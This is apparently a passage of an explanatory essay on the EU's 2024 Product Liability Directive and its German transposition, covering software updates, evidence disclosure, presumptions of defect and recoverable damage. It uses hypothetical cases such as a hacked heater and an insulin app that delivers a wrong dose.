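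If the manufacturer had supplied an update in 2029 and the owner had not installed it, the manufacturer would not be liable for a missing update, and a court could reduce or refuse compensation for other defects if the owner had been negligent. If the fire had happened in 2028, the manufacturer could have argued that nobody could yet have discovered the hole.

A heater that cannot receive updates would probably have left the manufacturer's control in 2027, which seems to favour manufacturers that sell devices they cannot repair. But such a heater might be defective from the start if it does not meet cybersecurity requirements. The Institute points to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation that requires manufacturers to provide security updates.

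### Liability without a right to an update

The heater's owner can claim compensation after the fire but could not have used the Directive to demand an update in 2029. The preamble states that the Directive creates no obligation to supply updates. Wagner calls this sentence a mystery and argues that Article 11(2) implies a duty to supply them, at least if the threat of liability counts as a duty. He accepts that a consumer who wants the update itself must rely on contract law, such as the rules implementing the EU's 2019 directive on digital content.

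The distinction matters most before anyone is hurt, because it affects whether manufacturers repair security holes. A manufacturer that expects claims for injuries or fires has a good reason to repair a hole. It has much less reason if the hole mainly exposes private information or causes purely financial loss, because the Directive does not compensate such harm when it occurs alone. The EU added a sanction that Rott had not proposed, and left the express update duties he wanted to other laws. National tort law remains available, and the collection by Ebers and colleagues includes a chapter by Beate Gsell and Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer on competing national liability rules and liability for services.

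Rott returned to these duties in a blog post, *The Digitalisation of EU Product Safety Law*, about the Commission's June 2021 proposal for a regulation on general product safety. He wrote that the existing safety rules focused on the first sale, and that it was unclear whether they covered protection against hackers who might steer a smart car into a tree. Only a few member states applied them to software as such. The proposal required products to stay safe throughout their life, even if they learned, and covered cybersecurity. According to the Commission, it also covered software, though Rott thought it did so in a "fairly hidden way", through the word "item". After a recall, consumers would have a right to a repair (possibly through an update), a replacement or a refund. Rott warned that the authorities lacked the staff and money to enforce such rules.

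The post concerns product safety and predates the 2024 Directive, so the comparisons between Rott's proposals and the adopted text are not his own. He may discuss the Directive in two handbooks, the one edited by Dauses and Ludwigs and the 2025 edition of *Verbraucherrecht*, but the comparisons do not draw on them.

### The development-risk defence

The European Union kept the development-risk defence in Article 11 but extended the period for assessing scientific and technical knowledge. The relevant time is now the time of sale "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The word "or" could suggest that a manufacturer may choose the earlier date. The preamble does not settle the point, since one passage mentions only the period of control and another repeats both alternatives. The later date fits the rest of the reform better. Under that reading, the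 defence in the heater example would fail once the researchers had made the hole public. The standard is still the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone.

Article 18 allows member states to depart from the defence in two ways. A state that already holds producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep its rules if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state may introduce or amend such rules only for specific categories of products, and must show that the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest. It must then normally wait up to six months while the Commission considers issuing a non-binding opinion.

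The German government's bill, as Wagner described it in April 2026, keeps the defence and does not use the option to exclude further categories. It also keeps an existing German exception that prevents producers from using the defence for approved products containing genetically modified organisms.

Wagner supports both decisions. German courts already refuse the defence for manufacturing defects, and safety technology invented later does not make an older design defective, so the defence covers very little. He knows of no German producer that has succeeded with it in 40 years. He also finds it hard to justify singling out further categories of products. He thinks that if the defence were abolished, it should be abolished for all products, but Article 18 does not allow Germany to do that now.

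The lack of successful cases suggests that injured people lose little through the defence, but also that producers would lose little without it. Court records do not show how often claimants settle or give up because of the defence. According to Wagner, genetic engineering is excluded from the defence because harm in that field is particularly hard to predict. The same could be true of some learning systems, and Rott conceded in 2018 that certain developments in them may be unforeseeable. Article 11 contains no exception for such systems, so a manufacturer could still invoke the defence after an accident caused by a defect that no available test would have revealed. Germany could later propose an exception for them under Article 18.

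## The 2024 Directive on evidence, damage and compensation

An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them before the manufacturer needs a defence. Rott regarded this as the main obstacle for people harmed by software, and wanted producers to have to prove that their products were safe. The EU refused, as it had in 1985, and Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps the burden of proof on the claimant. But claimants can now obtain evidence from the defendant, and in some situations the court must presume a defect or a causal link until the defendant disproves it.

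Suppose a man with diabetes uses an app that reads his blood sugar from a sensor, calculates how much insulin he needs and makes a pump deliver it. The app learns from his readings. One night in 2028 it delivers twelve units instead of his usual four. His blood sugar drops so low that he has a seizure and breaks his shoulder. He can see the dose on his phone, but he cannot inspect the model that calculated it.

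### Disclosure of evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who has gone to court can ask for relevant evidence the defendant holds. He must first present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The dose history, the hospital's blood test and a doctor's statement that the dose was far too high would probably be enough. At this stage he does not have to explain what went wrong inside the app.

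The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and must consider the legitimate interests of both sides and of third parties. It might order the developer to produce the logs from that night, the update history and reports of similar overdoses, but not all the model's training data. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council warn against unspecific searches for information, but they expect a defendant to compile new documents, if necessary, from the material it holds.

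A developer cannot refuse to disclose evidence merely because it contains a trade secret. The court can protect the secret, for example by restricting who may read the document. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form if the cost is proportionate. This matters for learning systems, because the patient could not interpret a file containing millions of model parameters.

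If the developer shows that it needs evidence for its defence, the patient, too, may have to disclose his meal entries or sensor data.

If the developer fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the app was defective, but that failure alone does not lead it to presume that the defect caused the injury. The sanction resembles the one Rott proposed for producers that keep no records, but Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and creates no duty to record anything. The preamble does address products that the law requires to log their operation. If such a product cannot do so, the missing function counts as a breach of safety requirements and leads to a presumption of defect. Where the law does not require logging, a developer that kept no logs has none to disclose and faces no penalty under Article 9, although Rott's proposed logging duty would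 have covered this case.

### When the court presumes a defect

Besides a refusal to disclose, Article 10(2) contains two other grounds for presuming a defect.

One ground for the presumption is a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the risk that led to the damage. If the law required a maximum dose and the app had none, the patient would benefit from the presumption, but a breach of a packaging rule would not help him. He may be able to use a safety authority's findings to prove the breach, which would save him much of the technical work.

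The other ground is an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. Rott had already interpreted the 1985 Directive in much the same way, citing the German ruling on the dehumidifier that caught fire, so this ground mainly gives that interpretation a firmer legal basis.

It helps less with software whose errors are hard to recognise. If the app had delivered 40 units to a sleeping man who had eaten nothing, the malfunction would be obvious. But 12 units may be correct after a large meal, and the developer could argue that the patient had entered one. A learning system can easily produce a wrong result that looks reasonable, and the patient would then need another way to prove the defect.

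Under Article 10(3), once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Too much insulin typically causes a sudden fall in blood sugar, so the patient would easily meet this condition if he had suffered one. It would be harder to meet if he claimed that months of slightly wrong doses had damaged his kidneys, since long-standing diabetes can also cause kidney damage.

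### When proof is too difficult

Article 10(4) is the most important provision for learning systems. It applies if, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must then presume what he cannot prove, provided he shows that it is at least "likely".

Suppose the developer discloses everything, but the experts still cannot say why the model chose twelve units. The preamble names machine learning as a source of complexity. A claimant must argue that his case is difficult to prove, but he does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works. The patient must still show that a defect is likely, perhaps with evidence that the app had overdosed other users after similar readings, or that the sensor worked properly and he had entered no meal.

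The Directive does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, Article 10(4) comes close to Rott's fallback proposal of lowering the German standard of proof from near-certainty to that level. But Rott wanted the lower standard for every product liability claim in Germany, and Article 10(4) applies only when proof is excessively difficult. For other claims, the preamble leaves the standard of proof to national law, so a German claimant with an ordinary technical dispute may still have to prove the claim to near-certainty.

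The developer can rebut any of these presumptions and can also dispute that the patient faced excessive difficulties. German procedure normally requires full proof of the contrary to overcome a statutory presumption, so the developer would lose if it only raised doubts and the cause remained unclear. To meet that standard, it might show that the patient had entered 120 grams of carbohydrate instead of 12 and that the app had asked him to confirm the figure.

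Once a court presumes a defect, the developer is in much the same position as under Rott's reversed burden of proof. But Rott's rule would put that burden on the developer from the start. Under the Directive, the patient must first bring a claim, obtain the documents and probably pay an expert, without knowing whether the court will find his difficulties excessive. If the expert considers a defect possible but unlikely, the patient loses under the Directive but would have won under a reversed burden.

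Before the Commission presented its draft, the consumer organisation BEUC (2022) called for the burden of proof to shift. Another consumer organisation, vzbv, which had commissioned Rott's opinion, criticised the draft because it did not place the burden on manufacturers. vzbv's executive director, Ramona Pop, said that the Commission had missed the chance for a fundamental reform. According to the preamble, the EU deliberately chose a lighter solution than reversing the burden.

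### Rott's later work on proof

Rott returned to questions of proof, this time in the law on unfair commercial practices, which covers, for example, websites designed to manipulate their users. He was one of eight researchers who wrote BEUC's *Digital Fairness for Consumers* (2024), and according to the University of Oldenburg, he focused on the burden and standard of proof. BEUC warns in its summary that enforcement against providers of complex AI systems is almost impossible unless the rules on the burden of proof change.

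The journal version of *Towards Digital Fairness* (Micklitz, Helberger and colleagues, 2024) names Rott as the author of the part on the burden of proof. That part proposes a new Article 12 for the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, "largely borrowed" from the Commission's draft of the product liability reform. A claimant who plausibly showed an unfair practice could demand a "meaningful explanation" from the trader and, where necessary, evidence. If the trader did not comply, the court would presume that the practice was unfair. It would also presume that the practice had caused the consumer's loss if the loss was typical of such practices.

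The threshold of plausibility "should not be high". The trader would have to explain in plain language how its algorithm works and why it produced the result in question, though not necessarily reveal the algorithm itself. Courts would protect trade secrets, but the trader could not use them as a reason to withhold an explanation. The proposal is stricter than Article 9 of the 2024 Directive on one point, because the duty would extend beyond evidence that the trader holds. A trader using another firm's infrastructure would have to make sure that one of them could provide the explanation. Under such a rule, the developer of the insulin app could not avoid explaining a result by pointing to a cloud company that keeps the logs.

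The proposal is milder than what Rott wanted for product liability in 2018, because the claimant must still make the case plausible first. The article does not assess whether the product liability draft goes far enough for people injured by products, so it does not show that Rott had changed his mind about them. He had also discussed shifting the burden of proof to the trader in an earlier paper on the same reform, Jull Sørensen, Rott and Sein's *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness*. In May 2026 the DSA Observatory (2026) cited the 2024 article when it argued for reversing the burden of proof in the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act.

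In his next study for BEUC, the *Comparative Legal Study on Procedural Rules and their Impact on Collective Redress* (2025), Rott and four colleagues compared how Belgium, Germany, Italy and Poland handle actions in which a consumer organisation claims compensation for many people. They call for easier disclosure of evidence, a lighter burden of proof and better funding, including from outside investors. EU law allows such actions in product liability cases, among others. If the insulin app had harmed 500 patients, an organisation could sue for all of them and pay for one expert report instead of 500.

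### The objection to disclosure

The disclosure rules are unusual for Germany, where courts have traditionally held that a party need not give its opponent the material it needs to win. The German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) objected to the rules in a statement of 5 March 2026, included in the hearing papers of the Bundestag (2026). Its first demand was to preserve procedural fairness in the disclosure rules, which are in sections 19 and 20 of the government's bill.

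Critics of such rules often compare them to discovery in the United States, where parties can demand categories of documents from each other before trial. The cost of producing these documents can push a defendant to settle a weak claim, and a competitor might learn business secrets.

Article 9 is much narrower than American discovery. The claimant must already have a plausible claim before a court, and a judge decides what the defendant must produce. Cost is still a reasonable concern for a small software firm that has to search years of logs and explain them in plain language. The burden will depend on how strictly judges apply the proportionality test.

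Consumer organisations reply that without disclosure the injured person often has no case. Writing about collective actions, BEUC (2025) complained that courts often expect claimants to identify the exact document they want, which an outsider can rarely do. The insulin patient illustrates the problem, since he cannot name a log file that he does not know exists. BEUC wants courts to order disclosure of categories of evidence, and to presume that evidence a company withholds would have supported the consumer. The 2024 Directive already contains such a presumption for defects.

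### What the injured person can recover

Article 6 extends the types of damage covered by the 1985 Directive to include medically recognised damage to psychological health. If the patient develops an anxiety disorder after the seizure, he can therefore claim for it as well as for his shoulder. The preamble to the German text (European Parliament and Council, *Richtlinie über die Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte*, 2024) requires a medical certificate for psychological damage and an effect on the person's general state of health. The patient can recover treatment costs and lost earnings, and compensation for pain as far as national law provides for it.

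The Directive now expressly covers the destruction or corruption of data, as Rott had proposed. If a faulty update deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim the cost of recovering them. But if they can restore the files from a backup for free, they suffer no material loss. The EU leaves data leaks to data protection law.

The Directive does not cover data that the owner also uses for work, even if the use is mainly private. It excludes damage to physical property only if the owner uses the property exclusively for work. A freelance translator whose laptop burns can therefore claim for the laptop but not for the mixed private and business files on it. The preamble gives the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason for the stricter rule on data. Rott's proposal concerned the consumer's data, and he did not discuss mixed use in his ten proposals.

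The 2024 Directive drops the 500-euro threshold, as Rott wanted. This matters particularly for data, since recovering files from a disk may cost only 200 euros. Article 15 also forbids national law to limit liability towards the injured person, so Germany can no longer keep its 85-million-euro cap.

The Directive still excludes damage to the defective product itself. Article 6 now expressly extends this exclusion to a product damaged by a component that the product's manufacturer installed or approved, such as a car's built-in software. If the owner installs another firm's program without the manufacturer's consent and it ruins the car, the exclusion does not apply and the owner can claim from the program's developer.

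Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not on their own lead to liability under the Directive. If a trading app's faulty software loses a customer's savings, the customer must rely on contract law or another part of national law. The Directive therefore excludes much of the harm that software causes without injuring anyone or deleting data.

### Time limits and insolvent producers

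The three-year and ten-year limits remain, but Article 17 now allows 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear and the injured person could not sue in time. This is less than the 30 years Rott had in mind, but it applies to all products.

A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product, but an ordinary update does not. A manufacturer may therefore control a device for 15 years and still escape liability under the Directive for a fire in the twelfth year. Rott's argument that a harmful update has its own starting date might help the owner, but not if the fire resulted from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update. Rott expects the ten-year limit to cause no difficulty for digital products, but it could do so for long-lived connected devices.

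The Directive doesn't adopt Rott's proposal to require producers to insure themselves. Article 20 requires the Commission to report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. Member states may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money, for people who cannot recover damages because the liable firm is insolvent.

The EU has given claimants more firms to pursue instead. If the insulin app's developer is based outside the EU, the app's importer and the developer's authorised representative in the EU are liable too. If neither exists, the firm that stores and ships the product is liable, which helps with a pump but not with a downloaded app. A seller is still liable only as a last resort, but it now has just one month to name a responsible firm in the EU or its own supplier. The same applies to an online marketplace if it leads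 consumers to believe that it supplies the product itself. These rules reduce the risk that no liable firm can pay, though an importer may have as little money as the developer.

### Claims based on fault

The Directive does not affect fault-based claims under national law. These remain important because injured people can bring them against people who are not producers. If a clinic had set the insulin app to the wrong body weight, the patient would have to sue the clinic under contract or tort law and could not use Articles 9 and 10 against it.

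The Commission had planned to make these claims easier too. In September 2022, on the same day as its product liability draft, it proposed an AI Liability Directive. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant had proved the defendant's fault, courts would also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had influenced the system's output. BEUC had insisted that the two reforms be closely linked. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

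People harmed by someone's careless use of an AI system therefore depend on the rules of each member state. German courts have made manufacturers disprove their own fault since 1968, but this rule does not generally apply to a business that only uses a product. The withdrawal matters most for discrimination and purely financial loss, because the 2024 Directive does not cover them.

### The new German law

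The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, commented on the government's bill on 30 January, starting with the costs for manufacturers, especially component makers. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee held its public hearing on 13 April (*Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung*, 2026). Because the 2024 Directive again fully harmonises national law, the committee could not have removed the duty to disclose evidence, even if it had agreed with DIHK.

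Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the final vote for 8 October. The Bundestag passed the law that week, according to the coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 1 December, Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported on the technology site ifun.de that manufacturers would be liable for apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, and that consumers could then claim for lost data.
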